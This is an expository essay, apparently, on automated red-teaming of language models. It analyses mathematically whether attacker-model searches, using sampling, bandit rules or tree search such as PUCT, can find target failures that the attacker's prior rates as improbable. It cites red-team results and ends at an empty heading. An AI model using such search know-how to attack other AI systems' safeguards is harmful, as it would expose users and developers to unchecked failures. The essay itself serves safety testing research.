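# Can model-guided red-teaming find failures that its own prior rates as improbable?

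## How a guided search for failures works

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In AI safety, a red team looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, such as a question that draws an insult from a chatbot or an instruction in a web page that tricks an AI agent into uploading private files. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, used to anticipate Soviet threats. AI developers use it to find faults before release. They do some of the work manually and automate some of it, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a mix of the two.

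Automated red-teaming uses one language model to write test inputs for another, the target. The writing model can produce hundreds of thousands of inputs, but mostly ones to which it assigns a high probability. The target may have faults that appear only on inputs to which the writing model assigns a tiny or zero probability. Whether a search can find those faults depends on how it chooses what to try next.

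### Once round the loop

The search is a loop of four steps. An attacker model proposes a test input. The target, the model or system under test, answers it. A judge, either another model or a simple program, decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge's score influences what the attacker model proposes next, and the loop repeats until the budget of attempts or computation runs out. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) denotes the attacker by A, its prompt by p, the target by M, the target's answer by M(p), and the judge by R.

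Much later work builds on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, but with a different prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone. A smaller model checked the chatbot's replies to half a million questions and flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as offensive.

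That first run had no feedback, since each question was an independent draw from the same model. Perez and colleagues then added feedback in several ways. One method put earlier questions into the attacker model's prompt as examples, strongly favoring those that had worked. A question that the judge scored at 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to enter the prompt as one scored at 0.1. Another method fine-tuned the attacker model on its successes. The most effective was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher score. It raised the failure rate above 40%.

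Perez and colleagues expected a model to be able to find a large share of its own problems, which is a reason to use the same model as both attacker and target. In their example, the attacker asked about a specific entity whose email address the target had memorised. But a model that shares the target's knowledge probably shares its gaps as well. Gopher seldom writes inputs that were rare in its training data, and it also had few examples from which to learn how to respond to them as a chatbot.

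Current systems run the same loop with far more training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studies one version. In one pass, the attacker model writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, the target answers all 1,536, and the judge marks each attack as a success or a failure, which is the only reward. An update then makes the successful attacks more likely relative to the unsuccessful ones for the same behaviour, and the updated model writes the next batch.

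OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that also adapts within a single test by sending a prompt, observing the reply and trying again. Its attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt made the target fail, was 84% on one set of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. So guided search can do far better than people on a fixed set of tasks. But this rate counts a scenario as soon as one attack works, so it doesn't show how many other ways of failing went untried.

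A plain success score does not reward a search for finding varied failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes variety a requirement. Its search looks for a limited set of prompts that do as much damage as possible, but the prompts must differ from one another and the hits must span six threat categories. With equal budgets, the search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in an open-weight model, while manual experts found 12. The categories are still fixed in advance, so a failure outside all six adds nothing to the coverage score.

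### How a language model gives a text a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

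Products of this kind shrink quickly. If each token in a twenty-token prompt has a probability of one half, the prompt has a probability of about one in a million. Almost every particular text is therefore improbable, including ordinary ones. A search's chance of finding a failure depends on the total probability of all the texts that trigger it. For example, a fault that appears on any question about tax law is easy to find, even though each such question is improbable.

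A language model computes token probabilities from raw scores using the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax always gives some probability even to absurd continuations, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. An unmodified language model therefore has every text in its support, the set of inputs with more than zero probability.

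People rarely leave it alone. Three common settings change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature divides every raw score by a number t: values below 1 concentrate probability on the favourites and values above 1 spread it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both top-k and top-p then rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the effects look like this:

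| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (t = 1) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.647 | 0.167 | 0.118 | 0.068 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 0.909 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature makes token D more or less likely but never removes it, while truncation (top-k or top-p sampling) sets its probability to exactly zero. Truncation applies at every step, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one excluded token gives the whole text zero probability, however likely the rest is.

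Truncation makes sense when the aim is readable prose. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text, and they blamed a tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each unlikely but together drawn too often. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that cutting off tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, which the model only approximates. The guarantee doesn't rule out that the discarded tokens also occur in real text, and some of them may be the ones a red team is looking for.

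Perez and colleagues sampled from their attacker model with top-p at 0.95 throughout. Their half a million questions therefore could not include some that Gopher itself gave a positive probability. Similar settings are still normal. The model card of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, recommends top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for one of its modes, as quoted by a forum user, PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*. Some closed models don't let users change these settings at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a user sets, so a red team using it as an attacker model could not widen the sampling that way.

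Where the sampling settings can be changed, a simple way to try to reach unlikely inputs is to raise the temperature. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) report in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that doing so added very little coverage of the prompts that make the target fail. A few prompts can differ greatly from one another and still miss most of the ways a target fails.

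The prior is the set of probabilities that the attacker model gives to its options before any search. The proposal distribution is the one from which the search draws its next attempt. Truncation can make the two differ before the first attempt, and feedback or training can increase the difference.

### Two meanings of "improbable"

An improbable failure may be one that the attacker model rarely proposes, or one that users rarely encounter after the target is deployed. These two meanings are easy to confuse because both concern rare inputs, but they depend on different distributions.

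Let e(x) be the chance that the target fails on input x. It need not be 0 or 1, since a target that answers at random can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Let q(x) be the probability that the search proposes x, and d(x) the probability that a query in deployment is x. Then

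chance that one attempt finds a failure = Σ q(x) e(x)

chance that one deployed query meets a failure = Σ d(x) e(x)

The target's weakness, e, is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ, and nothing forces q and d to agree.

Perez and colleagues noted that a failure can be rare in the search but common in use. Their attacker model had absorbed biases from its training data and favoured some topics and groups of people over others, so they advised examining even small clusters of failures, because those failures might be more common in deployment. The mismatch is worse when a model is used far more often than it is tested. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure has a probability of one in ten million under q but one in a hundred thousand under d, a search with half a million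 attempts will probably miss it, while a service with a billion daily queries will produce it about ten thousand times a day.

Conversely, a search may constantly hit strings that almost no ordinary user would ever type. Some attack methods use the target's internal gradients to adjust a string of characters, and Beutel and colleagues note that the results look unlike anything real users would send, even hostile ones. These strings can still cause harm because, as Perez and colleagues observe, an adversary needs only one attack to succeed. Adversaries also run their own searches, with a different q, and once somebody publishes a working attack, its probability in deployment can rise suddenly.

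A search that finds no failures is therefore evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases it tested, as Perez and colleagues note. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result may not hold even for inputs close to those tested. Measuring how often failures occur is a different task from finding an input that causes one, a distinction that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also makes. For the search question, "improbable" means improbable under q, meaning that the attacker model rarely or never proposes the input.

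### Zero, small and shrinking probability

If a failure has zero probability under the proposal distribution, no number of samples will find it. The search can find it only if the distribution changes, for example through a looser truncation setting, a different prompt or another source of inputs.

Independent draws will eventually find any failure that has a fixed positive probability, however small. If each draw has probability p of producing the failure, finding it takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is one in a billion, that may be too many attempts to be practical, but more computation or a better proposal distribution always helps.

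A search can miss a failure forever, even with an unlimited budget and a positive chance of finding it on every attempt, if that chance shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the chance is 1/100 on the first attempt and halves after every miss. The chances over all attempts add up to 1/50, so the search has at least a 98% chance of never finding the failure.

Feedback can produce this kind of decline, because raising the probability of successful attacks lowers the total probability of all others. In the most successful reinforcement learning run by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker model had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which often drew an offensive reply. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing by tracking the average distance between attacks on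 the same behaviour. After 24 updates, that distance had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its value before training in three runs, while the success rate kept rising. The distance doesn't measure any one attack's probability, so some rare attacks may not have become less probable.

### A toy target

A small invented example makes the three cases easy to compare. Imagine a target that fails only when a prompt combines one particular language out of 50, one particular format out of 20 (a recipe, perhaps, or a legal contract) and one particular topic out of 100. There are 100,000 combinations and exactly one of them works. The attacker model picks the three features independently. It gives the needed language a probability of 1/1000, the needed format 1/100 and the needed topic 1/100, so the working combination has a probability of

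1/1000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. Picking each feature evenly at random would hit it once in 100,000 attempts on average. The attacker model's prior thus makes the failure a hundred times harder to find than blind guessing does. The language accounts for a factor of 20 and the format for a factor of 5, while the topic gets exactly its even share. In the basic version the judge reports only success or failure, and a prompt with two features right scores no better than one with none.

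Plain sampling leaves the probability at 10⁻⁷. Top-p sampling at 0.95 reduces it to zero if the attacker model picks the language in a single step. At most 49 languages can have a probability of 1/1000 or less, and together they hold at most 0.049. Languages with a probability above 1/1000 therefore hold at least 0.951, which is more than the 0.95 cutoff, so top-p sampling excludes the needed language.

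If only one combination works, training on successes has no effect until the search happens upon it. Every attempt before then fails, and under the reward that Tava describes, a group of attacks with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. If the target also has an easier fault that many English prompts trigger, training rewards those prompts and shifts probability towards English. If that lowers the probability of the needed language from 1/1000 to 1/100,000, the probability of the rare combination falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, even as the attack success rate rises.

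## What a low probability costs a search that samples

The toy target's only working combination has a probability of one in ten million under the attacker model's prior. If the search draws prompts independently from that prior and doesn't adjust after misses, it needs ten million draws on average to find the combination.

### The price of one hit

Let p be the probability that one draw triggers the failure. The draw then misses with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent misses multiply, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

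chance of at least one hit in n draws = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses this formula for a language model's repeated attempts at a problem and rewrites it as 1 − e^(−cn), where c = −ln(1 − p). When p is small, c is almost equal to p, so the chance of a hit depends only on np. A 95% chance requires e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = ln 20, or about 3. The search therefore needs roughly 3/p draws, which is 30 million draws for the toy target.

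| Draws | Chance of a hit, sampling from the prior (p = 10⁻⁷) | Chance of a hit, guessing evenly (p = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 500,000 | 5% | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 63% | almost 100% |
| 30 million | 95% | almost 100% |

Perez and colleagues' first run had half a million questions. A run of that size would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding the toy failure.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that each has the same chance p. But draws often share something, such as the instructions that a red team gave the attacker model. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, represent the shared factor by a random variable Z and the chance of success given that factor by q(Z). The chance that k draws all miss is then the average of (1 − q(Z))ᵏ over the possible values of Z. As k grows, this average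 falls towards the probability that q(Z) is zero, which they call the blind-spot floor. Suppose that half of all reasonable instructions make the toy failure impossible to propose and the other half give it a chance of two in ten million. The average chance is still one in ten million, but a red team that picks one set of instructions and keeps it has a 50% chance of never finding the failure.

In their software repair experiment, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of 500 tasks in a single attempt. If each task had a 67% chance on every attempt, eight attempts would solve 99.99% of them. In fact, the model solved 79.0% within eight attempts and 79.2% within sixteen. The average was misleading because the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that such a plateau doesn't show that the remaining tasks are impossible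 for the model, because sixteen attempts can't distinguish a task with no chance of success from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

### Why bandit guarantees do not reach prompts

A search that learns from its results should do better than blind repetition. The standard model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payout. Each pull uses one turn and gives information about only that arm, so the player has to divide turns between the arm that looks best and arms that might be better. In red-teaming, an arm could be a prompt and a payout could be a failure of the target.

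A popular family of rules, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", handles this by adding a bonus for neglect. In round t, the rule pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payout so far + b √(ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the player has pulled that arm and b is a constant. *In-Domain African Languages Translation Using LLMs and Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives the rule in this form for choosing among models.

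An arm's bonus shrinks when the player pulls it and grows slowly while the player pulls other arms. Suppose b = 1, payouts are between 0 and 1, and an arm has paid nothing in ten pulls. Its bonus is 0.83 in round 1,000 and would be 1.18 in round one million if it still had only ten pulls. By then the player would choose it over an arm that pays 0.9 on average and has had nearly all the pulls, since that arm's bonus is close to zero. The logarithm grows without limit, so the player keeps returning to every arm for as long as the game lasts.

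Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does well on all bandit problems must keep returning to inferior arms, about as often as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer showed in 2002 that a simple UCB rule keeps its losses to that logarithmic order. The bonus contains no prior, so an arm that looked hopeless at the start gets the same treatment as any other. (PUCT, the rule in AlphaZero-style tree search, does multiply its bonus by the prior.)

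However, the bonus divides by N, so a UCB rule must begin by pulling every arm once. For the toy target, with the 100,000 combinations as arms, this opening round takes 100,000 pulls and is certain to find the failure, whereas sampling from the prior takes 30 million draws for a 95% chance. This works because somebody has already listed the languages, formats and topics. The list also lets a search mix in some evenly spread draws.

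Raw prompts have no such list, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens. No search could finish the opening round. It would never try most arms, so the guarantee that it tries every arm again and again has no practical value.

### Drawing options from a reservoir

A closer model is the bandit with infinitely many arms, which *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) traces to work by Berry and colleagues. At each turn, the player either draws a new arm from a probability distribution, called the reservoir, or pulls an arm drawn earlier. In automated red-teaming, the attacker model is the reservoir. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) also treats a language model that proposes designs as the reservoir, and its theorem depends on how much probability the model gives to designs that score close to the best.

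When options far outnumber trials, finding the best one is not a realistic aim. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives the example of recommending podcasts when tens of thousands of new ones appear every month. Theorems in this area therefore aim for an arm in the best fraction α of the reservoir. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, ask for an arm whose average payout is within ε of that fraction, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm first draws

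(1/α) ln(2/δ)

arms, and then pulls them repeatedly to find a good one. With α at one in ten million and δ at 5%, the first stage draws 37 million arms. This is nearly the same calculation as the 30 million above. It comes out higher because the algorithm divides the permitted 5% risk between its two stages.

Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, reduced the expected number of pulls to the order of

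log(1/α) × log(1/δ) / (α ε²)

Aziz and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, but without the factor log(1/α). Every algorithm has some reservoir on which it needs at least that many pulls, so a better way of choosing arms can't remove the factor 1/α in general.

The same factor appears when the target fails only some of the time on a bad prompt. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) studies an infinite supply of coins in which each coin has probability α of being "heavy", meaning more likely to land heads than the others. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) compares algorithms that know α or the two rates of heads in advance with algorithms that know neither. All the upper bounds in its comparison contain 1/α, so they grow as heavy coins become rarer, even for algorithms that know α.

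The theorems are stated in terms of a fraction of arms because, as Gong and Sellke explain, a reservoir may produce near-best arms with arbitrarily small probability. Without some assumption about the reservoir, no fixed number of draws is enough to find one.

"The best 1%" here means 1% of the attacker model's probability, not 1% of all possible prompts, so a different attacker model would have a different best 1%. Suppose the toy target also has an easy fault that 1% of the attacker model's prompts trigger. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding a prompt in the best 1%, but a search can meet that guarantee by finding only the easy fault, without ever trying the rare combination.

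### Working through the options in order

Sampling also wastes draws by repeating likely prompts. A search can avoid this by building prompts step by step and keeping track of what it has tried. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) analyse one such method, Levin tree search, in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*. The possible sequences of steps form a tree whose root is the empty sequence. A policy, which serves as the prior here, gives each next step a probability, and the probability of a sequence is the product of its steps' probabilities, as with tokens in a text. The search expands a sequence by checking whether it reaches the goal and, if it doesn't, adding its continuations to the list of candidates.

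Orseau and colleagues prove that a search that always expands the most probable candidate first can miss a goal forever, even one with a positive probability. In their example, the first step leads left or right with equal probability. The left branch is an endless chain with only one possible next step each time, so every sequence along it has a probability of 1/2. The right branch splits in two at every step, so sequences of two or more steps there have a probability of at most 1/4. The search never expands those sequences, because the chain always has a candidate with a probability of 1/2.

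Levin tree search instead expands the candidate with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, so a long chain gradually becomes more expensive than the alternatives. In the version by Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, a target at depth d with probability π satisfies

number of expansions ≤ 1 + d/π

The bound holds because, when the search reaches the target, every explored branch ends at a sequence whose depth is at most d/π times that sequence's probability. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the depths add up to at most d/π. The number of expanded sequences, not counting the root, is at most the sum of these depths, so it is also at most d/π.

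If a target needs ten steps and the prior gives each a probability of 0.1, the target's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound is 10/10⁻¹⁰, or 10¹¹ expansions. Raising each step's probability to 0.5 would lower the bound to about 10,000 expansions, because the improvement compounds over the ten steps.

The 2023 paper also gives a nearly matching lower bound. Apart from a small correction, the number of sequences that rank at least as high as the target is at least d/π divided by two numbers: the average depth of the branch ends plus one, and the number of options per step minus one. With ten equally likely options per step, this comes to about a billion. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tightened the upper bound by avoiding double counting. Their formula adds up 1/π for every sequence on the path to the target:

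1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰

That is the number of sequences in the whole tree down to depth ten. When all options are equally likely, the policy doesn't guide the search, and the search may have to try every sequence.

Sampling is sometimes at least as good as working in order. The 2018 paper shows that drawing whole sequences of up to ten steps finds a target within an average of at most 10 divided by the total probability of all targets, counted in steps. For a single target at 10⁻¹⁰, this bound is 10¹¹, the same as for Levin tree search. With a thousand such targets, the bound for sampling falls to 10⁸, while the bound for Levin tree search stays at 10¹¹ because it depends on the easiest single target. Neither method has any guarantee for a target that needs a step of zero probability.

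### Coverage by the base model

Reinforcement learning changes the model's distribution during training, so an algorithm might steer the model towards a rare attack sooner than sampling from the original distribution would find it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) examine how much this can help in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In their setting, an algorithm samples responses from a base model and receives a reward for each. In red-teaming, the base model would be the attacker model before training, each response an attack, and the reward the judge's score.

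The algorithm looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best compromise, π*, gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any response:

C = largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

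The coefficient C is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance, so a large C means poor coverage. In the toy example, say the working combination earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If β is about 0.062, the best policy uses the working combination half the time, so C is 0.5/10⁻⁷, or five million.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

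- Each response has d numerical features, and a policy multiplies the response's base probability by e raised to a weighted sum of the features divided by β, then rescales. The weights are what the algorithm learns.
- Some policy of this form equals π*.
- The feature vectors and the weight vectors have length at most 1, and the rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 1.
- The algorithm can sample from any policy of this form, including the base model, but it sees the features only of responses it has sampled.

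Now take any algorithm that reaches its accuracy goal on every problem with at most Y responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. Let T_data be the number of rewards it asks for and T_comp the number of samples it draws. By Theorem 2.1, either

T_data ≥ Y/8

or

T_comp ≥ Ω( min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* } )

where Ω means "at least a constant times". So the algorithm must either have an eighth of all possible responses judged or draw a number of samples that grows with the smallest of three quantities.

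The proof uses a case with a single good response, which the base model rarely gives and the algorithm does not know in advance. The algorithm can guess weights until one guess favours that response, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C samples.

The theorem's bound is weak for small problems. With β at 0.062, the middle quantity is only about 3,200, the square root of ten million, although the coverage coefficient is five million. An eighth of the toy target's 100,000 combinations is 12,500 judgements, which a red team could easily make. The bound becomes severe when β is very small and the responses are free text, because nobody can judge an eighth of all possible free-text responses. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it proves that hard problems exist for every algorithm but doesn't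 show that any particular target is one of them.

The theorem counts queries, so it needs no unproved assumption about computing time.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that achieves the lower bound up to polynomial factors. In its first phase, it collects a reward judgement only when a sampled pair of responses differs in features from the pairs already judged. The number of judgements therefore doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient, which saves a lot of work if the judge is a person. The number of samples still grows with the coefficient, because the algorithm can't get a judgement on an attack it has never drawn.

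### What the theorems leave open

The worst cases behind these bounds contain few useful hints. In the hidden-response construction, for example, the algorithm learns little until it finds the one response that matters. Real attacks, however, often share parts, and a judge can sometimes recognise partial success.

Aziz and colleagues mention separate bandit research in which similar arms have similar payouts, so each pull also gives information about neighbouring arms. Foster and colleagues get a different benefit from structure by exploring one step at a time, which they call multi-turn exploration. The work required then depends on the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single step. That factor can be 2 or less when the coefficient for a whole sequence of H steps is 2ᴴ or more. In the toy example, no single step needs a factor above 1,000. This reduction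 requires a stronger assumption, that the best policy has the same feature-based form at every step.

Partial feedback can help just as much. If the toy target's judge reported which of the three features were right, the search could keep each correct feature once it was found. This would take at most 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200 draws on average, instead of ten million. For the ten-step target, if a reliable signal marked the right path at step five, Levin tree search could solve each half separately, with a bound of about 500,000 expansions per half, or about a million in all instead of 10¹¹.

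Even an imperfect signal can shorten the search. Orseau and colleagues (2024) describe a tree with two options at each of 100 steps and 1,000 clues at step 50, of which 999 are misleading. Without the clues, a search may have to go through about 10³⁰ sequences. A search that finds all the clues and then explores below each of them needs about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is still far too many but smaller by a factor of more than 10¹¹.

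Partial scores don't always make a search efficient, though. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves lower bounds that grow exponentially with the length of the text, even for algorithms that can use an approximate scorer on any unfinished text.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured both effects, poor coverage and partial credit. They trained models to produce one exact line from a film, with a reward only for a complete match. The results depended heavily on how often each model produced the line beforehand, which they measured with 10,000 samples:

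| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers then gave partial credit for getting close to the line, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model initially answered correctly 3.9% of the time. It reached 10.2% with an all-or-nothing reward and 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. A version trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at 0% under both rewards, although its partial-credit score rose to about 0.6.

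Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. But their successes with partial credit started from base rates of about 0.5% and 4%, tens of thousands of times higher than the toy failure's. The reward for the mathematics problem also gave credit for five components of a known solution. A red team looking for an unknown failure has no such solution, so it must guess which partial results deserve credit.

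## How tree search treats options its prior rates low

Levin tree search tries options in an order that the prior fixes in advance. Monte Carlo tree search changes its order as scores come in, though modern versions also use the prior. It became prominent in computer Go, and engines such as AlphaZero and several red-teaming methods now use it. In a game, each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. In red-teaming, a node can be the conversation so far and a branch can be the next message to the target.

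### From selection to backup

The search repeats a pass of four stages, which Weichart (2025) sets out in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, a formula picks one branch at each node until the pass reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. **Expansion.** The search adds a new node there.
3. **Evaluation.** A neural network estimates the new node's value. Older programs instead play the game out, often with random moves, and use the result.
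4. **Backup.** Every node on the path adds one to its visit count and updates its average value.

The *Alphazero Primer* for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine, explains that the engine plays the root move with the most visits after a fixed number of passes. The selection formula mainly determines whether the search finds a surprising move, since a branch without visits has no evidence in its favour.

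### UCT and PUCT

The classic formula, UCT, applies the UCB bandit rule at every node. It picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average value so far, n its number of visits, N the number of visits to its parent node, and c a constant. In the version that Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) describe in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, the search tries every untried branch of a node once before it repeats any. A Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, so a first round at the root is affordable, but every node further down needs a first round of its own.

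AlphaZero and its successors use PUCT, which picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy network's prior for the move. A move with half the prior gets half the bonus, and the search doesn't have to try every move once before it can revisit any. This lets it explore a few plausible moves deeply without visiting hundreds of others.

PUCT descends from a bandit rule called PUCB, by Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, which appeared in a journal in 2011. Rosin assumes a predictor that gives every arm i a weight Mᵢ above zero before the first pull, with weights that add up to 1. PUCB takes the usual UCB rating and subtracts a penalty of

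(2 / Mᵢ) √(ln t / t)

in trial t, so arms with low weights start far behind. An untried arm counts as having an average payoff of 1, the maximum.

Regret is the payoff that a player loses by not pulling the best arm every time. Rosin proves that PUCB's expected regret over n trials is at most

17 × (1/M\*) × √(n ln n)

where M\* is the weight of the best arm. If the predictor gives the best arm a weight of one half, the bound doesn't depend on how many other arms there are. If the weight is 0.01, the bound says nothing for about the first 50 million trials, because until then it exceeds the largest possible loss of 1 per trial. The ordinary UCB rule has a worst-case regret of order √(K n ln n) with K arms. Leaving constants aside, Rosin's bound is therefore better only if M\* is above 1/√K. For the toy target's 100,000 combinations that means a weight above 0.3%, and the attacker model gives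 the working one a weight of one in ten million.

A lemma in the same paper shows that an arm is never pulled in n trials if its weight is at most M/(1.61√n), where M is the weight of any other arm. If one arm has a weight of 0.9, an arm with a weight of 0.0001 goes untried for at least 31 million trials.

Rosin's guarantee does not automatically cover PUCT. Weichart points out that AlphaZero's creators presented PUCT as a variant of PUCB, but the two formulas differ and they never published a complete proof. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a later justification, showing that PUCT's visits approximate the best trade-off between high expected value and staying close to the prior. The weight on the prior shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so evidence from the search eventually outweighs it.

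### When PUCT first tries a move

Suppose one move has taken nearly all the visits so far and another has had none. Call the difference between the favourite's average value and the value assumed for the untried move the gap. The untried move has n = 0, so its bonus is cP√N. Ignoring the favourite's own bonus, the search picks the untried move once

cP√N > gap

which means

N > (gap / (cP))²

With a gap of 0.2 and c = 2, the parent needs 100 visits before the search tries a move with a prior of 0.01, and a million before it tries one with a prior of 0.0001. Dividing the prior by 100 multiplies the number of visits needed by 10,000. If the prior is zero, the bonus stays at zero, and the search never tries the move as long as the gap is positive.

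The favourite's bonus lengthens the wait, but it matters less as the prior falls. The table assumes that the favourite holds all the remaining prior:

| Prior of the untried move | Visits needed, ignoring the favourite's bonus | Visits needed, including it | Average draws needed when sampling from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 260 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 11,900 | 1,000 |
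| 0.0001 | 1 million | 1.02 million | 10,000 |

For the lowest prior, PUCT takes about a hundred times as long to try the move as random draws from the same prior would. PUCT is slower because the low prior and the low assumed value both delay the move, while random draws depend only on the prior.

These are visits to one node, and nodes deep in a tree get only a small share of the total. In *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017), a thread on a computer-Go mailing list, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto reported that moves with a prior below 0.1% don't get searched in practice, and that he regularly saw positions in which such a move won. Another programmer, Erik van der Werf, had noted that the search would eventually sample every relevant move if it had infinite simulations. This is compatible with Pascutto's report, which was about searches with a limited budget.

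A formula with a firmer theoretical basis can make the wait longer. Weichart compares PUCT with UCT-P, which keeps UCT's logarithm and puts the prior inside the square root:

Q + c √(P ln N / (1 + n))

By the same reasoning, an option gets its first visit only when N > e^(gap²/(c²P)). With the same gap and c, an option with a prior of 0.01 is first visited when N reaches about three, but one with a prior of 0.0001 isn't visited until N reaches e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

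One visit is rarely enough, because the new move may lead to a good result only after further choices. The search keeps returning to a move until its bonus falls below the gap, which gives the move about cP√N/gap visits. With a gap of 0.2 and c = 2, a move with a prior P of 0.01 gets only about 100 of the first N = 1,000,000 visits. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the long-run result as the policy that makes the ratings of all moves equal.

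### The value of a move nobody has tried

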